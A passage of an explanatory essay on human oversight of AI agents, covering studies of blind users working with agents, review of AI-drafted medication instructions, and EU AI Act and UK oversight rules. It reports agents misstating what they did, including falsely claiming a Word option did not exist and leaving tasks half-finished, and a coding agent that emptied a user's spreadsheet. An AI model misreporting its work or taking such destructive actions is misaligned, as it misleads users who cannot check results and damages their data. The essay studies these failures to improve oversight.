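Participants found it easy to give Operator instructions but hard to check the outcome. Operator worked in a remote browser and sent back pictures of it, which participants' screen readers couldn't explore, so they had to rely on Operator's own reports of what it had done. Blind users of MagenticLite, which also streams pictures, could well have the same trouble.

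The confidence ratings are a little worrying. Participants appear to have tried nine tasks with each agent, which would mean they completed about 61 percent of them with Morae, yet they rated their confidence at 6.6 out of 7. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether people noticed when Morae failed. In the Magentic-UI experiments, a clearer interface made people more confident about wrong answers they had accepted, and a reassuring sound could do the same.

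One participant wanted Morae to report its confidence in the options it suggested, to know when to explore the page without its help. Another was comfortable letting the agent proceed but thought other blind users would want more pauses, and proposed a setting for this. Such a setting would be safest if it could only add pauses, as with PlowPilot's predictions.

### OLLA: three weeks of everyday use

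In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues tested an agent for longer and on people's own computers. They built OLLA, a Windows program that opens with a keyboard shortcut and gives audio feedback after every action. Eight blind people aged 24 to 68 used it for three weeks and issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word, Excel and Zoom.

OLLA ran on GPT-5, which completed 52.5 percent of the commands, partly completed 34.3 percent and failed 13.2 percent. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, and the best of those, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 48.5 percent. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since, so a current agent would probably do better.

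The rate also covers only the tasks people chose to try. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on a type of task after it failed a few times. For example, failures with advanced formatting in Word led some to avoid similar work in OneNote.

Partial completion is especially awkward for someone who can't see the result. When GPT-5 finished only part of a task, it had done 68 percent of the necessary steps on average. An agent asked for Arial in size 14 might change the font and forget the size. An agent asked to save a Word document as a PDF opened the export window and selected PDF, but never pressed "Save". In both cases, much of what the user heard as the agent worked would have sounded right.

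In another case, the agent failed to find the custom margins option in Word and wrongly reported that it didn't exist. A sighted user could quickly see the option in the menu, but a blind user would have to search the menus item by item to prove the agent wrong, and might reasonably believe the agent.

The model also made errors by relying on familiar steps and settings. To insert a comment in Word, it followed Microsoft's published instructions and went to the "Review" tab, but the command was under "Home" in the version in use. When people asked for custom margins, it sometimes chose the preset "Normal" or "Narrow". This resembles the sparkling water problem, except that here the users had stated their preference.

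### Help that leaves the user in charge

After the three weeks, the participants described what they wanted besides automation:

- Before acting, they wanted an agent to explain a chart, layout or dialog so that they could decide whether to delegate at all.
- When stuck halfway, they wanted to know where they were and what to do next, without handing over the task.
- Before anything important or hard to undo, they wanted to approve, change or stop it. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said.
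- They wanted to learn how an application worked, so that they could do the task themselves next time.

Only the third is a request for a permission prompt. The others ask for information that a sighted person gets by looking around.

Screen reader users who write software also seem to value being asked. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) followed 16 of them as they tried GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In the first session they used its autonomous agent mode most. Two weeks later, 12 of 15 said they frequently used the mode that needs confirmation before it changes files, and 10 said the same of agent mode. One participant explained that after the agent had edited several places in his files, he was never sure he had checked them all. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users moved the other way, towards automatic approval. Two weeks and 15 people aren't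 enough to establish a general difference between the groups.

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *From Struggle to Success* by leaving every action to the user. Their assistant, AskEase, is an add-on for the screen reader NVDA. A user who doesn't know how to add page numbers in Word, for example, presses a shortcut and asks. AskEase checks the screen and the relevant documentation, then gives numbered keyboard instructions. She moves through them with "next step" and "previous step" shortcuts while her focus stays in the document, so she doesn't lose her place.

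If a step doesn't work, the user can press another shortcut to ask for help with it. AskEase then examines which keys she pressed and what her screen reader said. It can often determine whether she pressed the wrong key or the instruction was wrong, and it offers a new instruction.

Twelve blind people tried unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel, with 20 minutes for each pair of tasks. They completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and 6 of 24 with their usual tools, mostly chatbots and search engines. They also found the work less frustrating with AskEase. Ordinary instructions often relied on screenshots or told them to click things, which one man said he had to translate into his own experience.

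AskEase also made mistakes. It recommended a shortcut that another program already used, and in a separate test it described Chrome menus that don't exist. The user notices such mistakes quickly because her screen reader doesn't read out what the instruction led her to expect. Each step is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since nothing happens until she presses a key. A wrong formula is harder to catch this way because Excel will accept it.

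One participant, a developer, used his own coding agent to finish both Excel tasks in under eight minutes without opening Excel. With AskEase, he completed one in 20 minutes. However, the coding agent emptied his spreadsheet along the way, and he had to restore the work from a copy he had made. He had the skills to recover, but Chen and colleagues argue that other users would need to learn to notice and repair such damage, which is partly why guidance remains useful. They didn't test whether people could repeat the tasks later without help.

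An agent can also do the work itself and explain each step. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) introduces a test of this with 225 tasks on 16 web interfaces. The agent must say what it is doing and why, and mustn't claim that something has changed before the page shows it. In 43 tasks, it must also stop for approval. For a payment, it should fill in the details and ask before pressing the final button.

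The best of three models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 11 of the 25 tasks that Patapati used for the comparison, and the runner-up succeeded in ten. These figures may somewhat understate the models' success, because an agent that reached the goal by a different route from the recorded one would be marked as failing. They also combine all the tasks, so they don't show how often a model paid without asking. A program scored the explanations and no blind person heard them, so we don't know whether the higher-scoring ones would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

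### Who the studies leave out

Morae, OLLA and AskEase had a total of 34 participants, nearly all of them regular screen reader users who were already comfortable with computers. OLLA excluded anyone who lacked experience with everyday computer tasks. People who have recently lost their sight and are still learning to use a screen reader might need the help most, but also have the most trouble following a stream of sounds and announcements.

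The studies included few people with low vision. Five participants in the Morae studies were legally blind, but the OLLA and AskEase studies included only blind people. A person who magnifies the screen sees only a small part of it at a time, so an agent may press a button outside her view. She may want the magnifier to follow the agent, or to hear a spoken note when something happens elsewhere on the screen.

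None of the three papers reports on people with motor or cognitive disabilities. Peng and colleagues say that Morae would need adjustable controls for people with motor disabilities and simpler text for people with cognitive disabilities. Pausing to ask for a date, a ticket type and a class is convenient for someone who types quickly, but answering could take minutes with a single switch. Someone with a memory impairment might need the form to repeat what she had asked for.

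Morae's and OLLA's feedback also relies on the user's hearing. A deafblind person who reads a braille display would miss the tone Morae plays when it needs an answer. One participant suggested adding vibration, which could at least let such a user know that the agent was waiting for her.

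## Medication instructions that must pass human review

Most of the tools described so far rely on the user to step in. This works badly for medication instructions, because a patient who reads "every eight hours" can't easily tell that her doctor prescribed a tablet every twelve. Somebody else has to catch the mistake before she sees it.

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, describe a system in which a language model rewrites medication instructions after a consultation for a particular kind of reader, such as someone with a cognitive disability or low vision. Software checks each draft, and a person must review any draft that triggers a warning before the patient gets it. The paper presents a design and reports no user study. However, clinicians already review AI-drafted notes and messages, and several studies suggest what they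 miss.

### From prescription to draft

In a hypothetical case, a doctor in Madrid prescribes an antibiotic to a woman with an intellectual disability and low vision. She should take one tablet every 12 hours, but not with milk, which makes this drug less effective.

The system starts from profiles of different readers and rules for adapting text to them, which draw on user testing and accessibility standards. For this patient, the rules might call for short sentences, high contrast and a pictogram for each step. Each requirement has an identifier linking it to the parts of the page it affects, so if a reviewer corrects a sentence, the developers can find the rule behind it.

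The language model then fills in a fixed structure of headings and sections. This keeps the layout predictable, but the model still writes the sentences. Its draft might include "Tome una pastilla cada doce horas. No la tome con leche." ("Take one tablet every twelve hours. Don't take it with milk.")

### An easy text with the wrong dose

The first automatic check measures readability. Jerry and colleagues use two Spanish formulas, one of which José Fernández Huerta published in 1959:

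L = 206.84 − 0.60P − 1.02F

P is the number of syllables per 100 words, F is the average number of words per sentence, and a higher score means an easier text. The draft has 11 words, 20 syllables and two sentences:

P = 20 ÷ 11 × 100 ≈ 181.8

F = 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5

L = 206.84 − 109.1 − 5.6 ≈ 92

If the model wrote "ocho" (eight) instead of "doce" (twelve), the score would stay the same because both words have two syllables, but the patient would take three tablets a day instead of two.

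| Draft | Score | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tome una pastilla cada doce horas. No la tome con leche. | 92 | None |
| Tome una pastilla cada ocho horas. No la tome con leche. | 92 | One tablet too many each day |
| Tome una pastilla cada doce horas. | 71 | No warning about milk |

The score drops in the last row only because the deleted sentence had shorter words. The remaining sentence is as easy to read as before. Fernández Huerta designed the formula for samples of 100 words, so its scores can vary widely on a text this short.

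Software can also get the formula wrong. Many published versions define F as the number of sentences per 100 words. Law (2011) points out in *Error in the Fernandez Huerta Readability Formula* that this definition would make a text score worse when its sentences get shorter. It gives the correct draft a score of 79 instead of 92.

The second check is for preservation of meaning. It uses BERTScore, which represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. Suppose we compare the wrong draft with the correct one. Ten words match perfectly, and "ocho" and "doce", which appear in similar sentences, have a similarity of 0.8:

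(10 × 1 + 0.8) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.98

Even a similarity of zero would give a score of 0.91. Real scores would differ a little, because changing one word also changes the context of the others. In practice, the software would compare the draft with the original clinical text, so replacing a technical word with a simpler one would also lower the score, perhaps as much as the wrong dose does.

A companion paper, *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026), suggests how such scores might trigger a review. In one example rule, a text goes to an expert if its readability is above 80 and its BERTScore is below 0.85. The rule is meant to catch text that reads well but has lost its meaning. It would miss the draft with the wrong dose, which scores 92 for readability and about 0.98 on BERTScore. With the mistaken formula, the draft's readability score would be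 79, so the rule wouldn't apply however much meaning the text had lost.

The third check, AlignScore, estimates how well the source supports each sentence of the draft, then averages the results. A wrong dose might lower the average sharply in a two-sentence draft but barely affect a longer one. Suppose nine sentences score 0.98 and the one with the wrong dose scores 0.10:

(9 × 0.98 + 0.10) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.89

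Moreno and Martínez use 0.80 as the warning level in another example rule, and at that level this draft would not trigger a warning. The lowest sentence score would be a better trigger than the average.

Comparing the draft directly with the prescription is more reliable. Jerry and colleagues require a review when the draft contradicts the structured medication data on the dose, the timing or how to take the drug. Here the prescription has 12 hours between tablets and the draft has 8, so the draft goes to a reviewer regardless of its other scores. The software still has to read the number in the draft correctly. If the doctor entered the wrong interval, the draft will match the prescription, and only someone who knows the drug is likely to notice the mistake.

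Missing safety warnings also trigger a review, but they are harder to detect because there is no sentence to check. The software would need a list of the warnings that each drug requires. A general AI checker may miss these omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to consider each thing in a clinical note that is worded differently from the transcript. A model that followed this literally would never look for a warning that the note left out.

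### Scores as warnings

Jerry and colleagues treat the scores as warnings because scores are a poor measure of what people understand, particularly people with cognitive disabilities. A low score may be harmless, for example when a long drug name adds syllables. If the system rejected every draft with a low score, it could raise a draft's score by leaving out the drug name.

Even an established cut-off may have little to do with comprehension. *Validación de la Escala INFLESZ para evaluar la legibilidad de los textos* (Barrio-Cantalejo, Simón-Lorda and colleagues, 2008) applied Flesch-Szigriszt, the other formula in Jerry and colleagues' design, to 210 Spanish publications. Comics averaged 85, newsstand publications for adults 60 and scientific journals 38. The researchers set the lower limit for a "normal" text at 55, a compromise between two older scales, and recommended that health texts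 exceed it. This cut-off reflects what people in Spain commonly read. The study didn't test readers' comprehension, so it doesn't show what score a patient with an intellectual disability needs.

A single readability score for a whole document can also hide its hardest part. In *Análisis de la legibilidad lingüística de los prospectos de los medicamentos*, Ballesteros-Peña and Fernández-Aedo (2013) scored leaflets for 30 common medicines, where higher scores mean easier reading. Only ten leaflets reached 55. The sections on storage averaged 68, while those on what the medicine is for averaged 47.

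The scores are final only when the system doesn't flag a draft, because the patient then receives it without human review. Moreno and Martínez therefore propose that experts also review a sample of 5 to 10 percent of the texts that pass, and that the system never approve drug doses automatically.

Jerry and colleagues likewise send drafts with "safety-critical segments" to mandatory review. They also want to avoid having people review everything, but these aims conflict in their own example. Nearly every medication instruction contains a dose, which is surely safety-critical. If so, a person has to read almost every draft, and the scores mainly help by showing the reviewer where to look.

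### Who reviews what

The design divides the work among several people.

| Person | When | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reviewer | Before release | The draft, its source, the flagged passages and the reason for each flag | Correct the dose or warnings, edit the text, ask for a revision, approve or reject |
| Accessibility specialist | Before release | The draft, the reader's profile and the requirements it must meet | Change the wording or presentation, or ask for a revision |
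| End user | During review | The instruction as a reader would get it | Rate how easy it is to understand from 1 to 5, and comment |
| Supervisor | Over weeks or months | Numbers of alerts and reviews, and the types of failure | Adjust thresholds and investigate changes |
| System owner | After reviews | The log of decisions and reasons | Change rules, prompts and thresholds |

In the antibiotic case, the clinical reviewer sees that the interval in the draft doesn't match the prescription. She changes "ocho" to "doce" and records why. The accessibility specialist might point out that some patients find intervals hard to follow, and suggest "at 8 in the morning and at 8 at night" instead. A clinician would then need to confirm that those times suit the drug.

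Clinicians might not reword medication instructions in plain language themselves. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed notes from 200 consultations. Edits to medication prescriptions appeared in 27.3 percent and edits to language style in only 7.2 percent. Some clinicians also replaced patients' expressions with medical terms, which is reasonable in a note for colleagues, but patients need instructions in everyday words.

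Once a draft is flagged, the patient gets nothing until a reviewer approves it, which makes the reviewer a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Her effectiveness depends on how many errors she catches.

### What reviewers miss

AI drafts contain enough errors to make review necessary. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, tools that use a recorded consultation to draft a clinical note for a clinician to sign. About a quarter of the drafts contained a verified error, not counting invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented.

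The review article *For the record* reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, and that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when clinicians have less time. Ten doctors in training edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary by a physician and one by an AI tool, and the editors didn't know which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

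Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions in 200 ratings. They judged the AI-drafted summary worse on fabricated or wrong statements in 52 ratings (26 percent) and better in 19 (9.5 percent). Most of the 52 differences were slight, and the AI-drafted summaries were more complete. The editors had changed a smaller share of the AI text, 31.5 percent compared with 44.8 percent. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI drafts were better to begin with. It may also be partly because errors are easier to overlook in a well-organised text.

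The tool ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models would probably make fewer errors. The ratings also show only which version had more errors, not how many the editors missed. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with mostly nurses as participants, measured acceptance directly. Participants trusted incorrect AI recommendations less than correct ones on average, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

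Automatic checks miss errors too, which matters if they are used to choose what people review. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a physician and an AI checker assess the same 100 AI-drafted replies to patients. The physician found errors in 57. The checker, which could compare each draft with similar replies that clinicians had written, flagged 36. Even if all 36 flags were right, it missed 21 replies with errors. It also listed 75 specific errors that the physician had not recorded.

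Chen and colleagues chose about half the replies because an automatic check had flagged them, so 57 percent isn't the usual error rate. The labels came from only one physician, and another might have disagreed with some of them. Still, a hospital that relied on this checker alone to choose drafts for review would have let more than a third of the faulty ones through.

### When there are too many drafts

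The design doesn't say what happens when drafts arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 instructions a day, and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, as the doctors did in Small and colleagues' study:

1,000 × 3 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours

If the software flags only 100 of the 1,000 instructions, reviewing them takes five hours. Checking a random 5 percent of the other 900 adds about two and a quarter hours. Reviewing everything therefore takes several more full-time staff than reviewing only what the software flags, so a hospital will be tempted to decide that some doses are not safety-critical.

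Drafts that need heavy editing make the problem worse. An analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add to clinicians' editing (reported in Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026). In the real-world pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians made little use of AI drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them.

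When too many drafts are waiting for review, a hospital could hold them, but some patients would then go home without instructions. Releasing the drafts unreviewed would violate the review requirement. A safer fallback would be to give patients the pharmacy's standard leaflet and have a pharmacist explain the dose in person. This also takes staff time, and patients may find the leaflet hard to read, but it wouldn't contain errors introduced by the AI.

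### Reviewing cases and watching trends

Jerry and colleagues distinguish reviewing individual drafts, which they call human-in-the-loop, from human-on-the-loop supervision. (Moreno and Martínez use "on-the-loop" for expert review of individual texts as well.) A supervisor looks for patterns across instructions rather than reading each one: how often the system sends drafts to reviewers, what kinds of errors reviewers find, and whether these differ between groups of patients or between instructions for one drug and for several.

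Some problems are visible only to a supervisor who sees corrections from many reviews. For example, reviewers might correct wrong dosing intervals twice as often after a model update, mostly in instructions for patients taking several drugs. A reviewer who corrects one interval has no reason to suspect the software, but the supervisor can see the increase and investigate the update.

If reviewers keep replacing "every twelve hours" with clock times for readers with cognitive disabilities, the system owner could change the rules to make clock times the standard for that profile. In Herrmann's terms, repeated interventions would have led to a reconfiguration. The new rule would need its own review, because a mistake in it would affect every patient with that profile.

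The same mechanism could weaken the checks if overloaded reviewers start approving flagged drafts without reading them. Each approval would look like a false alarm in the log, so a supervisor who wants fewer false alarms might loosen the thresholds. More errors would then reach patients without review, and the drop in reviews could easily look like an improvement in the drafts.

A hospital could guard against this by putting test drafts with known errors into the queue, making sure they can never reach a patient, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The count would measure the reviewers' attention separately from the quality of the AI's drafts.

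How to set the thresholds is also unsolved. Jerry and colleagues give no values. Moreno and Martínez give examples but want each one calibrated for the reader and the subject. They propose a combined quality score that weights readability at 0.4, and preservation of meaning and clear structure at 0.3 each. With these weights, a gain of 0.075 in readability makes up for a loss of 0.1 in meaning. That may be acceptable for a notice about fishing licences, but medication instructions should have to state the dose correctly, however easy they are to read.

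Jerry and colleagues say the next steps include testing whether the automatic warnings agree with people's judgments across different profiles and studying how the system changes over time. A test should also measure whether patients take the right dose at the right time.

### Accessibility for patients and reviewers

Jerry and colleagues argue that accessibility is both a quality the instructions must have and a condition for oversight, because reviewers can't catch a problem in information they can't perceive or understand.

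The second role applies most obviously to reviewers with disabilities. For a pharmacist who uses a screen reader, the review page could begin with "Prescription: every 12 hours. Draft: every 8 hours", followed by the draft and the buttons for correcting it. This would help her colleagues too, since nobody can tell from "AlignScore 0.74" what to look for. The paper describes what reviewers should be able to do but reports no tests of a review page with reviewers.

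Pictograms need a separate check because the three scores measure only text. A draft could have the right words beside a picture of a clock that shows the wrong time, and a patient who relies on the picture would follow the wrong instruction. Patients who use a screen reader would hear the picture's description, which may not match the words or the picture. A human reviewer has to confirm that all three agree.

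End users with cognitive disabilities can tell reviewers whether a text makes sense to them, which specialists can't judge on their behalf. Their ratings need careful interpretation, though. Moreno and Martínez describe an experiment in which 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities judged simpler synonyms for difficult words. The older adults rejected all the suggestions 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent for the people with intellectual disabilities. Moreno and Martínez suggest that the second group may be more flexible, but some participants may have been reluctant to say no.

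A rating of 5 for ease therefore doesn't prove that the reader understood. Asking her to show on a clock when she would take the next tablet would be more informative. She could still rate the wrong draft 5, because "every eight hours" is easy to understand, so her review can't replace the clinician's.

The design gives the patient no way to question the instructions. She may know something the reviewers don't, for example that she has always taken this drug twice a day. A button marked "Ask a pharmacist about this", large enough for someone with low vision to find and labelled for a screen reader, would let her raise the problem before she takes an extra tablet.

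## What EU and UK rules require of oversight interfaces

The medication system has human reviewers because its designers chose to include them. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight for some AI systems. UK rules on public services and personal data also call for it, but in less detail.

Suppose 1,000 people have applied to a benefits office for housing support, and an AI system ranks the applications by urgency. Case handlers start at the top of the list and decide roughly 100 applications a day. One handler is blind and uses a screen reader. The AI Act calls the company that built the system the provider and the benefits office the deployer.

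### When sorting applications is high-risk

The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits on behalf of a public authority. In *Essential Services*, the European Commission gives examples of how it interprets that entry.

| What the system does | The Commission's view |
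|---|---|
| Ranks applications by eligibility and urgency | High-risk, because the ranking affects who gets help and when |
| Flags possible fraud for a case handler to investigate | High-risk, because a flag can delay or stop a claim |
| Suggests which team should assess an application | Outside the entry, because the system doesn't assess eligibility |
| Summarises medical reports for a case handler | Exempt, if it only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports |

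The housing system is therefore high-risk, even though a person decides every claim. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The exemption for summaries depends partly on a person checking the source, but it frees the provider from the duty to design the system so that such checks work. Small and colleagues' study of hospital summaries suggests that a busy case handler could still miss errors.

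The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include buying museum tickets or ordinary programming, so its oversight duties don't cover most of the agents described so far. A 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a set of codes for certification bodies, but this doesn't make agents high-risk.

### Article 14: what the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column applies them to the housing system.

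| Ability | What it could mean for a case handler |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it | She knows that it ranks people without a fixed address unreliably |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | She has seen examples of urgent cases it ranked low |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows whether a score of 87 measures urgency or the chance of eligibility |
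| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can move an application up the list |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | She can halt the ranking, and the files return to date order |

Most of these abilities make the overseer what Baum and Laux call a switch, since the system can carry on unless she acts. The article requires a gate for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

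The article requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it lets the provider either build a safeguard into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. An interface that lacks a control therefore does not necessarily breach the article.

Sorting also creates a problem that none of the five abilities solves by itself. If the system wrongly ranks an application 950th, nobody opens it until the tenth working day. If 100 more urgent applications arrive every day, nobody may open it at all. The handler can override the ranking but has no reason to, because she hasn't seen the file.

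The office could have handlers read a random sample of low-ranked files. If one in 20 is in the wrong place, the chance that a sample of 50 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Finding one misplaced file would help that applicant, and finding several of the same kind would show the office that the ranking has a fault. The interface could draw the sample for the handler and hide the score until she has made her own judgment.

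### Article 26: what the office must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Authority matters because even a well-designed screen is little use if the person using it isn't allowed to disagree with the ranking. The article leaves the office free to organise its own staff and doesn't specify how much time each case needs. An office could therefore train its handlers well and still give them a daily target that makes careful reading impossible, although the requirement to support them arguably rules this out.

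The office must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. As a public authority, it may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

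These duties correspond to what Jerry and colleagues call human-on-the-loop supervision. In this case, a supervisor could notice that people without a fixed address are repeatedly ranked near the bottom.

### Article 16(l): from the AI Act to accessibility law

Article 14 doesn't mention disability. The link is in point (l) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, under which providers must ensure that high-risk systems meet accessibility requirements "in accordance with" two directives:

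- The Web Accessibility Directive, 2016/2102, covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. It requires them to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, the same four principles that organise WCAG.
- The European Accessibility Act, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), covers listed products and services for consumers, including computers, ticket machines, banking and online shopping. It has applied since June 2025.

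Article 16(l) applies the web directive's accessibility requirements to the housing system. EN 301 549 turns the directive's principles into testable criteria, including those from WCAG. If a handler can't reach "Move up" from the keyboard, the system fails one of the WCAG criteria.

That route is clear if handlers work in a browser, because the web directive covers staff intranets published since September 2019. It is less clear if they use a desktop program, which is neither a website nor a mobile app. On a narrow reading, Article 16(l) applies each directive only to what it already covers, and mainly adds a duty on the supplier to the one on the public body. On a broad reading, every high-risk system must meet the directives' requirements, whatever its form.

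The broad reading has some support. Recital 80 of the Act, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls on providers to design for "full compliance with accessibility requirements, including" the two directives. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* says Article 16(l) "is not simply a cross-reference". But recitals help interpret a law and don't create duties of their own, so a supplier could still argue for the narrow reading.

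Article 14 may help the blind handler more directly, because it requires the system to enable the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". If the office assigns her to oversight and she can't operate the stop control, the system hasn't enabled her. Giving the job to a sighted colleague instead would be risky, because EU employment law requires reasonable accommodation for disabled workers.

Accessibility law may matter for consumer agents sooner than the AI Act does. An agent that buys things for its user might count as part of an online shopping service under the European Accessibility Act, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. This reading is untested, because the Accessibility Act was written with web shops in mind.

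### When the duties apply

None of the three articles applies yet. They were originally due to apply to listed uses, such as benefits, from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as evaluating benefit claims | 2 December 2027 |
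| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already on the market when the duties start | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The last row could matter most to the benefits office. The grace period depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, not on when the office bought its copy. If the provider sells one copy in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, the office could install the same system in 2029 and not have to comply until August 2030. The rule may also discourage improvements, since a provider might worry that rebuilding the handler's screen is a significant enough change to end the grace period.

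According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Providers that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but only once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. Until then, they have to work out for themselves what "effectively overseen" means. Jerry and colleagues also complain that the Act gives little guidance on building oversight into an actual system.

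### The same office in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A benefits office in Leeds would instead have to combine government guidance, data protection law and accessibility law.

The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* is guidance that the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. The fourth of its ten principles is "You have meaningful human control at the right stages". Under this principle, people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. For tools such as chatbots, which answer too fast for anyone to review each reply, the Playbook recommends thorough testing before launch, regular checks afterwards and a way for users to report a bad answer and trigger a human review.

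The Playbook's "stages" are therefore mostly phases in a product's life, from design to live operation, and only partly moments in a single task. The principle covers where the office should put people, but not whether it should show a handler which stage the software has reached. The Playbook also isn't law.

Data protection law has more force. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions, and treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the office must tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on health data, which would include decisions about a disability benefit.

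The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains what counts as meaningful involvement in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. Reviewers must do more than routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside other available information. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO wrote this guidance for the previous rules and put it under review after the 2025 Act, but the new test also depends on meaningful involvement.

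A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show that reviewers are careless, and the same is true of Claude Code's 97 percent approval rate. A Leeds handler's notes on individual files would be better evidence, as would a test of whether reviewers catch planted errors.

It is also unclear whether the ranking counts as a decision. If a handler reads each file and decides the claim herself, her involvement in that decision is probably meaningful. But the ranking, which no person was involved in, may already have left an applicant without housing for weeks.

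The Public Sector Bodies (Websites and Mobile Applications) (No. 2) Accessibility Regulations 2018 carried the EU's web accessibility directive into UK law and remained in force after Brexit. The government monitors websites against WCAG 2.2 at Level AA, a newer version than the one behind the EU's currently cited standard. The regulations also cover staff intranets, so they protect the blind handler if she works in a browser. If she uses a desktop program, she must rely on the Equality Act 2010, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. That duty protects her once she works there, whereas rules for suppliers would apply before the office buys the software.

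### What must exist and what must be visible

Many of these rules require something to exist without requiring anybody to see it. The table covers the EU office.

| Subject | What must exist | Who must see or hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | The overseer must be able to use it, but the Act sets no label or position |
| Overriding a ranking | The power to do so | The overseer, in no set form |
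| The system's limits | Instructions for use that describe them | The overseer must be able to understand them, but not necessarily from the screen |
| Logs | Records kept for at least six months | Nobody in particular |
| Use of AI in a claim | An entry in the EU database | The applicant must be told |
| The stages of the system's work | Nothing specific | Nobody in particular |

Neither the three EU articles nor the UK rules expressly require an interface to show the stages where a person can step in. This hardly matters for a system that only ranks, because there is one output to accept or change. But the office might instead use an agent that collects documents, checks incomes against a tax database, ranks the claims and drafts refusal letters. A handler who saw only the finished letter couldn't tell if the income check had used the wrong person's record. It would be hard to argue that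 she could "duly monitor" such a system, so Article 14 may in practice require its provider to show the stages. This is an inference from the article's purpose, and a provider could try to comply in another way, such as by sending every failed check to a person.

Authorities will also have to decide how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources and would have to cover many settings.

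A checklist for the housing system might check whether there is a stop button, whether the handlers have had training and whether they can change the ranking. An office could meet all three requirements even if nobody there has ever changed the ranking. An experiment could put 20 wrongly ranked files among 200 and count how many the handlers move, but it would need repeating for other benefits, other offices and handlers who use a screen reader. It might be sensible to use the checklist everywhere and reserve experiments for systems that can do the most harm.

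### A proposal to regulate the interface itself

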